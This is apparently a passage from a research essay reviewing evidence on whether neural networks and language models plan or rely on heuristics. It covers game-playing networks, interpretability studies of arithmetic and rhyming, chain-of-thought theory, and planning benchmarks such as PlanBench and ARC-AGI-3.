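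That aim is partly built into how the network plans. Half of each route starts at a target because the network's weights respond to how targets look. If the task were to line the boxes up against a wall, the kernels that extend routes might still work, but their starting points would have to come from something else. Some of Leela's look-ahead is similarly specialised, with the head in layer 12 playing a larger role when checkmate is near. A direct test of this dependence on the goal would change the goal while keeping the planning weights fixed.

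It is also uncertain how widely such planners arise. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a Sokoban network with a more ordinary design and in a network that plays a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment. Sokoban suits this kind of planning because a push affects only nearby squares and the network's channels have the same layout as the board.

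### Heuristics as parts of a planner

The Sokoban network is built from rules that are very shallow individually. For example, one kernel marks "right" on the next square in response to a feature of its surroundings, which involves almost no forecasting. The network plans by applying such rules many times, so that their results extend, erase and suppress one another. Yudkowsky had thought it possible for shallow patterns to combine into a planner, and this network is a small, concrete example.

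In Leela, heuristics and look-ahead can favor different moves. Heuristics in the early layers favor captures and checks, look-ahead helps to identify the one that works, and a preference for safety may then override it. A wrong move is therefore poor evidence that a network cannot look ahead, and a network that does look ahead may still not play the move it finds.

One network can thus contain both heuristics and look-ahead, and a planner can even consist of heuristics. This weakens the argument that deep learning systems cannot make high-impact plans because they are made of shallow rules. It does not show that they can make such plans, since the look-ahead found so far covers a few chess moves or a few dozen steps on a small board, under fixed rules. The forgotten puzzles also suggest that a network might reject an ambitious plan if the plan depends on an unusual step that looks bad by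 ordinary standards. Leela's learned bias against risky moves most often overrides its look-ahead on steps of this kind, such as queen sacrifices. The full Leela engine recovers the right move with enough tree search, but a network running alone has no tree search to correct it.

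## Heuristics and planning found inside language models

Yudkowsky described GPT-3 in 2021 as a mass of memorised shallow patterns, and he and Ngo roughly agreed that a shallow system would fail just outside its training data. But as with the two delivery drivers, passing or failing a test outside the training data doesn't show what method the system used. Researchers have since used probing, patching and ablation to look inside language models, as they did with game-playing networks, and have found both heuristics and plans.

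### How a model subtracts 68 from 226

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced how Llama 3 8B, Meta's language model with 8 billion weights, does this subtraction. The model receives each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, not as separate digits. A few attention heads copy information about the two numbers and the minus sign to the position of the equals sign. From layer 16 onwards, a probe can read the answer at that position.

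Neurons in the second half of the network produce that answer. Each one responds to a pattern in its input and can then raise the scores of certain tokens. For example, one neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. The neurons' contributions add up, so no single neuron has to pick out 158.

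A made-up example with four rules shows how this can work. Each rule gives one point to every answer that fits it:

- The answer is between 150 and 180.
- The answer is between 140 and 160.
- An even number minus an even number is even.
- A number ending in 6 minus a number ending in 8 ends in 8.

The right answer, 158, gets four points, while 148 and 168 get three and 157 gets two. The six even numbers from 150 to 160 would tie without the rule about last digits, but 158 would still score highest without the rule about even numbers, because every number ending in 8 is even.

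The real model has many more rules, and they overlap in a similar way. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for the model to get most sums right, and they matched 91% of these neurons to a recognisable pattern. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the sums that type's rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other sums fell less. Switching off several types that applied to the same sum reduced accuracy far more.

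They concluded that the model neither memorises answers to arithmetic problems nor follows a general procedure. The rule for results between 150 and 180 covers about 26,000 subtractions of numbers up to 1,000, so it is much broader than a stored answer. But the rules are unreliable. For example, a neuron for even numbers may fail to respond to some of them. The model made mistakes when its neurons gave the correct answer a little less support, not because it had too few rules. Slightly more neurons applied to the problems it got wrong than to the ones it got right.

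This is close to what Yudkowsky described in GPT-3, and training does not seem to move the model towards anything deeper. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of another model, Pythia 6.9B, from steps 23,000 to 143,000 of its training. The final set of rules built up gradually, and rules of this kind accounted for most of the model's accuracy throughout. They found no sign of an earlier or competing method.

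### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mixture of rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers used a method called attribution graphs. A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret, so they trained a stand-in for the model's neurons made of 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at once, and each often responds to something a person can recognise, such as a particular word or a number ending in 9.

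To build an attribution graph, the researchers run the model on one prompt and work backwards from its output, calculating how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others. They drop the features that matter little and group those with similar meanings, which leaves a diagram of the steps that may have led to the output. The diagram is only a hypothesis because the stand-in model is an imperfect copy of Claude. The researchers test it by turning features up or down in Claude itself and checking whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

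For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. One estimates the sum as "near 92". The other computes the last digit, which is 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had presumably learned that explanation from people's descriptions of addition, while training had produced a different way of doing the sum.

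The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in text that does not look like arithmetic. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year of publication, which was 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The original feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation would end.

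This feature is hard to classify as shallow or deep. It resembles one memorised entry in an addition table, but it represents something common to sums, journal references and astronomical tables. Another part of the model must detect that a reference requires addition, and Lindsey and colleagues could not yet explain how. A collection of simple rules can therefore apply very widely if the model has learned when to use each one.

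Another of their examples shows rules working in sequence. Given a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude first activated features for Texas and then used them to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude answered Sacramento. If Claude had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, swapping the features should not have changed its answer to Sacramento. The graph also contained a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so Claude was using both methods at once.

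### When a set of rules amounts to an algorithm

Othello is a useful test because its rules are simple. A player places a disc on an 8 × 8 board and flips any line of the opponent's discs caught between the new disc and another of the player's discs. Researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. They never showed it a board, but it formed an internal representation of one. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

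The 2024 analysis *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* looked at how the network works out which discs are where. The researchers' best guess was that it uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, though they could not rule out that it also uses a single compact algorithm. So a network can have a world model and still compute it with many heuristics, and finding either one is not evidence against the other.

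*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* defines rules of this kind precisely. Each rule specifies a direction, a number of discs and a square. It applies when that many discs in that direction have to be flipped before the line reaches a disc of the other colour on that square. Only 1,036 such combinations fit on the board, compared with about 10³⁰ ways to arrange black discs, white discs and empty spaces on its 64 squares. There are so few rules because each one depends on only one line of the board.

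All 1,036 rules also follow from the single sentence that explains flipping to a beginner, so whether the network has learned a list or an algorithm depends partly on whether one counts the rules or that sentence. School addition is similarly ambiguous. A child memorises 100 one-digit sums and a rule for carrying, but this counts as an algorithm because the child uses the same table for every column, however long the numbers are. A network with a fixed number of layers cannot repeat a step indefinitely, so it may need a separate copy of a rule for each place where the rule applies. A commenter on the 2024 analysis thought a bag of heuristics might be close to the best that Othello-GPT's design allows.

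A complete list and an algorithm give the same answers on familiar problems of a fixed size, so researchers need other tests to tell them apart. They can make the problem larger, since the child's method works on 20-digit numbers but rules tied to results between 150 and 180 do not. They can also damage part of the network. Damage to a shared procedure should affect every case, whereas damage to one of many separate rules should mostly affect the cases that rule covers. Nikankin and colleagues found the second pattern in arithmetic, although overlap between the rules limited the damage.

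A third experiment is to teach the network a new task that depends on the same law as the original one. Vafa and colleagues did this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) with models trained to predict the paths of planets. Under Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of distance. Suppose a model learns that the force on a planet is 36 units at distance 1 and 9 units at distance 2. If it had learned Newton's law, it should predict 4 units at distance 3. If it had learned only that the force falls to a quarter with each added unit of distance, it would predict 2.25. Both rules fit the two examples, so the prediction for a new distance shows which rule the model tends towards.

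Vafa and colleagues trained their models on many small datasets like this one and compared how the models extended the patterns to new cases with what Newton's law would produce. The models predicted orbits well but did not apply the law when adapted to new physics tasks. They behaved as if they had learned heuristics specific to each task.

The models may still have done more than memorise orbits. They could have learned the shapes of orbits without learning about forces, much as Kepler described planetary orbits accurately in 1609, 78 years before Newton published the law of gravity. But an engineer can't work out from Kepler's ellipses how hard a rocket has to push to leave its orbit. A planner has to predict what will happen after it changes something, and a model can be excellent at predicting undisturbed events without being able to do that.

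### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. A language model produces one token at a time, so it could write the second line without choosing a rhyme until the last word. The researchers expected Haiku to do this.

Researchers gave Claude a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Claude's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active on the line-break token before the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like" in the middle of the line by promoting phrases that make comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude changed the middle of the line to lead up to "habit" instead.

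The researchers then tried to make Claude end lines with words it would not have chosen. In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the end of the first line, and Claude ended the next line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. For example, a line about moonlight that had ended in "the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In one test, they changed the features at different positions and found an effect only at the newline.

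The suppression experiment is stronger evidence of planning than the 70% success rate. When a feature that was already active was suppressed, the line changed, which shows that Claude was using that feature. The 70% rate comes from activating features artificially, so it shows only that Claude can write towards an ending that someone else supplies. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, so either Claude does not always plan or their method misses some plans. They got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter.

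In 2021 Ngo asked whether writing a poem line by line, thinking only a few words ahead, would count as search. Claude used some elements of search when it wrote its couplet. It represented two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", and used the leading one to choose earlier words, which is look-ahead. But the experiments do not show that Claude predicted how each version of the line would turn out and chose the better one. The rhyme and the subject of the poem may simply have given one word more support than the other.

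### Whether larger models plan more

Other researchers have since looked for this behaviour in open models, whose weights anyone can download. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word helps cause it to write that word (forward planning) and also shapes the words that come before (backward planning). Predicting the future word with a probe is not enough to show planning. If a model is counting 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can probably predict that 12 is coming, but the model may not have planned it.

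Researchers tested five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which had between 0.6 billion and 14 billion weights. One task was to complete a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so the model has to take account of the noun that follows when choosing between "a" and "an". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest was consistently right, choosing "an" in over 80% of the cases that called for it.

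The successful model had features for "accountant" active before it wrote "an", and removing them made "an" less likely. The models with 4 and 8 billion weights had weaker versions of the same mechanism. When Hanna and Ameisen amplified the relevant features fivefold in cases where these models had failed, "an" became much more likely. This looks more like the gradual improvement Ngo and Shah would have expected than a new ability appearing suddenly.

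When writing rhyming couplets, even the largest Qwen3 model in the study mostly improvised. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the end of a line of poetry caused it to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. When the researchers substituted a different sound, the model used it in about 40% of couplets, not far below the 60% that rhymed normally. But the earlier words of the new second line did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach, so there was little evidence that the model had planned backward from the rhyme.

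Maar, Paperno and colleagues found more planning with a different test. *What's the plan?* (2026) took second lines that models had written, removed the first line and the last word, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. If the rest of the line had been leading up to a rhyme, the model should choose a word with the same sound more often than chance. This happened in all 23 models tested, which had between 1 and 32 billion weights. Changing the intended rhyme could also change the middle of a line. When a model was steered from "-ing" to "-ight", a line that had ended with "joy singing" ended with "golden light" instead.

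In both studies, planning was stronger in larger models, but the results differ on how much small models plan. The difference may come partly from the tests. Hanna and Ameisen were still steering the model towards the new rhyme when they checked whether the earlier words helped it reach that rhyme, which could have hidden a small effect. Maar and colleagues removed both the first line and the steering, so only the wording of the second line could help.

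The newline result has been harder to repeat. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from three families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the upcoming rhyme at the newline. To find out whether the models used this information, they patched activations between prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear", and counted how often the rhyme changed to match. The table gives the results for four of the models with every layer patched.

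| Model | Rhyme changed: patching at the last word | Rhyme changed: patching at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied much on the newline. In the other 13 models, patching at the newline changed the rhyme at most 7% of the time. Size alone cannot explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 has more than twice as many weights as Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, but Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma 3 27B and an older model, Gemma 2 9B.

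A model could still be planning even if the newline test finds no effect. It could retrieve the rhyme from the last word of the first line each time, using it to choose both the ending and the words leading up to it. The newline test shows where a model keeps the information, but Maar and colleagues' test of the wording is the one that shows whether the information affects the words before the final one.

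In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) initially reported that he had replicated Anthropic's result in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. But his interventions worked mainly at the last token before the rhyming word, where the model has only the next word left to choose, so an effect there is not evidence of planning ahead. In a July 2026 correction, he reported that intervening at the newline had no effect in either model.

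These studies also give little support to the idea that language models contain one general-purpose planner. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma 2 9B contribute little when the model plans an answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that models acquire planning piecemeal, learning it first for common tasks where it improves their predictions most. This is closer to the separate solutions Yudkowsky described than to the overlapping patterns he expected training to find. A model under stronger pressure to plan might still develop something more general.

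### From small models to current systems

The positive results probably apply better to current systems than the negative ones do. If a model with 14 billion weights can choose "an" because "accountant" is coming, a much larger model trained on similar text can probably do so too. But the lack of longer-range planning in the same small model is weak evidence about what a larger one can do. Current systems may also differ in the details. Nikankin and colleagues warn that a model that receives numbers one digit at a time might do arithmetic differently.

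Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary language-model training weakens the pressure to plan, because the model predicts each word of a text that somebody else wrote. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it is still given the correct "an" before it predicts the next word, so it never has to continue from its mistake. A model trained by trial and error on its own writing does have to continue from whatever it wrote, and they expect this to favour planning more. Developers now use such training widely, but none of these studies directly tested its effect on planning.

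The planning found so far also spans short distances. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the newline. In ordinary prose, their probes predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than guessing common words would. Models may still plan the general direction of a paragraph, which a probe for exact words would miss. But nobody has yet traced anything like a plan for a business or a scientific project inside a language model.

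Most of this evidence also comes from single passes, in which a model produces its next token without writing down any intermediate steps. A person who can only estimate 226 − 68 in their head can still get the exact answer by writing out the columns, and a language model whose neurons contain only rough rules may be able to do the same. Each line of working can apply a simple rule to the results of earlier lines. A system that can write thousands of words before it answers is therefore not bound by the limits of a single pass.

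## What writing out the reasoning adds

In September 2021, Yudkowsky told Ngo that simply adding layers to GPT-3 would probably not produce AGI. One of his reasons was that nobody could run GPT-3 "at a greater search depth", as they could with MuZero. MuZero is a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and uses it for tree search, so its operators can make it play better by letting it search for longer. Yudkowsky expected that operators would be able to improve the first really dangerous AI in the same way.

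GPT-3 had no obvious way to control how much reasoning it did. Users found that it did much better on mathematical word problems if they asked it to write out its steps, but nobody had trained it to use those steps well. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning models". These models write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and they can write more when a problem is hard.

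### What a fixed number of layers can do

A transformer passes every token through the same layers, however hard the question is. Each layer does many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that depends on the result of another has to happen in a later layer. A network with 96 layers can therefore do only about 96 steps in sequence before it writes its next token.

Researchers describe this limit by comparing transformers to TC⁰, a class of simple circuits that can get wider as the problem grows but never get more layers. *Let Me Think!* (2025) reviews proofs that such circuits closely approximate transformers of fixed depth and limited precision. If a standard conjecture about circuits is true, these transformers cannot reliably tell whether two points in a network are connected unless they write out some steps. For the delivery drivers, that means telling whether any open roads still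 join the depot to the hospital. The result is about maps of unlimited size, so a model may still solve the problem for a small town.

Fixed depth is less of a handicap than it sounds, because many long processes have shortcuts. Suppose someone flips a light switch 1,000 times. To know whether the light is on, a network doesn't have to follow every flip. It can add them all up at once and check whether the total is odd. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that a single layer is enough for this. They studied automata, which have a limited number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them:

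next state = δ(current state, input)

A shortcut gives the same states as following the rule step by step, but uses far fewer layers than there are steps.

Shuffling five cups is harder. Two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement of the cups, so a network can merge 1,000 swaps into 500 rearrangements, then 250, and so on, until one is left after ten rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that this kind of merging works for every automaton. Many automata also have a better shortcut, whose depth stays the same however long the sequence gets. The five cups have no such shortcut unless two classes of circuit that most researchers believe are different turn out to be the same. If the classes are different, any transformer of reasonable width that can't write anything down will eventually lose track of the cups.

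In experiments, networks trained in the ordinary way learned shortcuts for a wide variety of automata, but the shortcuts performed poorly on unfamiliar cases, including sequences of lengths not seen in training. For example, a network that adds up flips still has to learn which totals are odd, and short training sequences contain no large totals. A shortcut can therefore be exactly right on familiar problems and still fail on slightly different ones, as Yudkowsky and Ngo had expected of shallow patterns. Transformers that Liu and colleagues trained to write down intermediate states easily learned the step-by-step method instead.

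### Depth from written steps

Because a model reads its own earlier output, it can follow the cups by writing down their new order after every swap. Each pass then handles only one swap, so the model can follow 1,000 swaps in 1,000 passes.

How much a transformer gains from writing out its reasoning depends on the number of steps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that it gains little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length, or about 10 steps for 1,000 swaps. If the steps grow in proportion to the length, the transformer can follow any automaton, including the cups. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that, with polynomially many steps, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit of polynomial size can. With no limit on the steps, it can imitate any computer.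 *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that the proofs use the written tokens as a record of the computer's state and memory. According to *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026), even a small increase in the number of steps lets a transformer solve new problems.

A network can also work in steps without writing them out, by running its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, as the Sokoban network does. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such a network can do any fixed computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds.

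All these proofs are about what a transformer could compute with the right weights. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* states that they don't show that training will find those weights. Following the cups involves no search, because the model never considers an alternative. Writing out steps makes it possible for a model to search, but it still has to learn how.

### Training on checkable answers

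Developers teach models to write out their reasoning with reinforcement learning, usually on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and the program marks them. Training then makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at an equation and gets two right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25. In a common form of this training, each attempt's weight is its score minus the average, which gives 0.75 for a right attempt and −0.25 for a wrong one. Nobody marks the individual steps, but if in both right attempts the model put its first answer back into the equation, found that it did not fit, and tried another, training also makes the model more likely to write out those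 steps. Over many problems, this favours any habit that tends to lead to right answers, including checking and backtracking.

Written reasoning looks a lot like search. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) extracted the candidate solutions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning and checked each one with a simulator. On moderately hard puzzles, the model tried wrong solutions first and mostly reached the right one later. On easy puzzles, it often found the right solution early but kept exploring wrong ones.

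This search is looser than MuZero's. MuZero uses a fixed procedure to choose which move to explore next. A reasoning model uses the same network to propose an idea, judge it and decide whether to go back, so a bad judgement can end the search too soon. But it can drop a bad idea before starting its answer, which is an advantage over GPT-3, whose first attempt was usually its answer.

Yudkowsky's dial now exists in a rough form. Shojaee and colleagues found that models wrote more as puzzles got harder, but wrote less as they approached the size at which they failed, even though they had plenty of room to write more. Yudkowsky's doubt about adding layers alone has held up fairly well, since the gains in planning came with a new kind of training and more test-time compute. But the change was smaller than his contrast with MuZero might suggest. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, for example, has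 the same underlying network as DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model.

### A thousand moves without search

The Apple paper drew attention for a different result, about how the models failed. Its best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, which starts with a stack of disks on the leftmost of three pegs, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the rightmost peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

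To move ten disks, the player must first move the top nine to the middle peg, then move the largest, then move the nine back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the work and adds one move:

moves(n) = 2 × moves(n − 1) + 1

One disk takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and ten take 1,023. In general, n disks take 2ⁿ − 1.

That sounds like a formidable plan, but a player can carry it out by repeating two instructions. With an even number of disks, they are:

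1. Move the smallest disk one peg to the right, or back to the left-hand peg if it is already at the right-hand end.
2. Make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk.

With an odd number of disks, the smallest one moves in the opposite direction. The player never has to compare options or think about what a move will lead to, so the rule is a heuristic by the definition used here, and it works for any number of disks. Whoever first proved that it works had to reason about where its moves lead, as the dispatcher who wrote the rulebook did.

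A plan's length therefore doesn't show how much search was needed to find it. Lawsen (2025) made the same point in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply to Apple, by comparing Hanoi with Blocks World. Finding a plan for rearranging blocks is quick, but no known method always finds the shortest plan quickly, even though that plan has far fewer moves than the Hanoi solution for the same number of pieces. Apple told the models to find the shortest plan, but its simulator accepted any valid one.

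### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models on four puzzles and made each one steadily larger. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight disks. The models failed at about the same point even when the prompt included a method for solving the puzzle and they only had to follow it.

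Lawsen objected that a model might know the solution and decline to write it all out. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to keep the answer from getting too long. Lawsen also used the calculation behind LeCun's argument. If each token is right 99.99% of the time, a 10,000-token answer, roughly the length ten disks require, will be perfect only 37% of the time. He then asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Nearly all the programs worked, though he ran only a few trials.

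Lawsen wrote the comment with Claude, which did most of the writing, and a post quoted in *Bluesky Thread* (2025) describes it as intended satire. But it contained one clearly correct objection. Another of Apple's puzzles, River Crossing, involves pairs of actors and agents who share a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The puzzle is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but Apple had marked the models wrong for failing to solve it.

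Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases in a revised version and replied to the other criticisms. Lawsen had conceded that the models failed well before they ran out of space, and Shojaee and colleagues added that the first wrong move came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. Random slips don't fully explain this either. If the chance of a slip were the same at every move, the first mistake should come at about the same point however many disks there were, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and fewer than 50 with twelve. It also went wrong after about four moves of River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that examples of that puzzle were scarcer on the web, which would fit a system that relies on familiar patterns.

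They replied that a model asked for a program could produce one without reasoning, since standard solutions are probably in the training data. This is a good reason to doubt that the program shows understanding. It matters less for what such a system could achieve, because a planner with access to a computer can have the program generate the 32,767 moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so output length was much less of a constraint, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often making only legal moves but going back and forth without making progress.

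In River Crossing, Gemini reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle has a simple solution. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and they repeat this until everyone is across. This takes 197 crossings but no search. With five pairs and the smaller boat, very few sequences work, so the solver has to search for one.

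The Hanoi failures show that models of early 2025 could not reliably follow a simple rule for a few hundred moves. They are weak evidence about whether these models can search, because Hanoi doesn't require it. A model can go wrong either by choosing the wrong move or by losing track of the disks. *LEAD* (2026) separates these errors by making the model write down each move and the resulting position.

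### Whether training adds abilities

It is also possible that reinforcement learning makes a model better at using abilities it already had, without giving it new ones. As Shojaee and colleagues describe it, a 2025 paper by Yang Yue and colleagues raised this possibility by measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

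Yue and colleagues reported that the success rates of models with and without reasoning training converge as the number of attempts grows, which suggests that the models could already find the answers without that training. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts before training and 60% afterwards. Given 100 attempts, it would solve the problem at least once 99.4% of the time before training and almost always afterwards.

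Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning and non-reasoning models given the same total number of tokens. The two kinds did about equally well on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The reasoning models were ahead on the 2024 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and further ahead on the 2025 questions. The gap may have widened because the newer questions need more reasoning, or because fewer of them had leaked into the training data. People found the 2025 questions easier, which favours the second explanation. The reasoning models also had a clear lead on puzzles of medium difficulty.

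Allowing many attempts can also make a weak model look better than it is. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random has a 63% chance of getting it right within 1,000 tries. Random guessing is much less likely to solve a puzzle that requires a complete list of moves.

For long plans, the distinction between new and existing abilities may matter less than it seems. If training raises the reliability of each step from 90% to 99%, a 100-step plan that worked about once in 38,000 attempts will work 37% of the time, even though the model could already take every step before training. A high pass@k is also useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is right. A program can check mathematics answers, but nobody could test 38,000 plans for changing the world to find one that works.

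### Planning with disguised names

Researchers at Arizona State University created PlanBench in 2022 to test whether language models can plan. A model gets a list of possible actions, a starting position and a goal, and has to write a plan that works. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) called progress on the benchmark before o1 "surprisingly slow". The o1 model did far better than any earlier model but was still a long way from a perfect score. A follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), described earlier models as "approximate retrievers", which are much like the driver with the rulebook, and o1 as an "approximate reasoner".

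One version of the test disguises the names. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) describes making such a version of Blocksworld, the block-stacking problem, by consistently replacing words with vague or misleading ones. "Pick up" might become "polish". The problem itself stays the same, so a system that works from the stated rules could still solve it, but one whose heuristics depend on the original names would fail. Early language models failed almost completely on disguised problems.

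Some models still plan worse when familiar names are replaced. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the relations in small Blocksworld problems, such as "on" and "clear". A language model's rate of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% when all were replaced. The model never refused a problem, but it wrote more actions that were garbled or impossible in the situation.

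The strongest models lose much less. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tests models on 360 new problems of eight kinds, and a later revision added models from 2026. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, while the new ones have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps. The table compares the language models, which could not use any tools, with three classical planners (programs that search explicitly), which had 30 minutes for each problem.

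| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Corrêa and colleagues think training for reasoning probably caused the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, though the two models also differ in other ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much more reasoning when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. This is roughly how Yudkowsky's dial should work.

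Gemini's reasoning shows that it sometimes recognised a problem despite the disguised names. For example, it identified Sokoban from the structure of the rules and may then have used prior knowledge of the game. But it never recognised four of the eight kinds of problem, and on those four it solved only seven fewer problems in total with disguised names than with ordinary ones. Memory of familiar puzzles therefore cannot explain most of its success.

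Some of that success needed little search. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and built up from there, a simple method that works for problems of any size. The language models did best where a plan repeats the same few actions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems of one such kind. In Sokoban, where one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable, it solved 15 of 45, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu. But it did better than all three planners in Floortile, where the learning system that Aichmüller and colleagues built had failed, so the need for search doesn't fully explain which problems Gemini handles well.

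The models have also become much better at carrying out long plans since the Hanoi tests. GPT-5 produced one valid plan with 1,729 steps. If a single wrong step would ruin a plan that long, a model would need to keep its uncorrected mistakes to about one step in 2,500 to have an even chance of finishing it. The classical planners still need far less computation, often finishing within seconds on a single processor core, and are clearly better at finding the shortest plan. All 360 problems also came with a complete list of the possible actions and their effects, so the models didn't have to find out how each world worked.

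## What current systems achieve on hard, unfamiliar tasks

A planner in an unfamiliar situation often has to find out what its actions do, and may not even know what its goal should be. The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to test how well AI systems cope with this. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small video games that come without instructions. These games are a useful test of Shah's claim because a list of heuristics should do worst where nobody has had a chance to write or train the right ones.

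### Games without instructions

Each game appears as a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. The player has up to five keys and an undo key, and in some games can also click on a cell. The player gets no instructions on what the keys do or how to win, and nothing moves until the player acts. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, only objects, shapes, simple physics and characters that seem to have goals. The player learns the basic idea in an easy first level, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

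The designers tried to make each game unlike the others and unlike existing video games. To check this, they looked for a single program that could play two of the games, and treated the games as too similar if that program was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. The designers were trying to remove the shared structure that Yudkowsky's deep patterns capture, and their check is close to a practical test for it. The games still have some things in common, since each requires the player to explore, guess the rules and plan.

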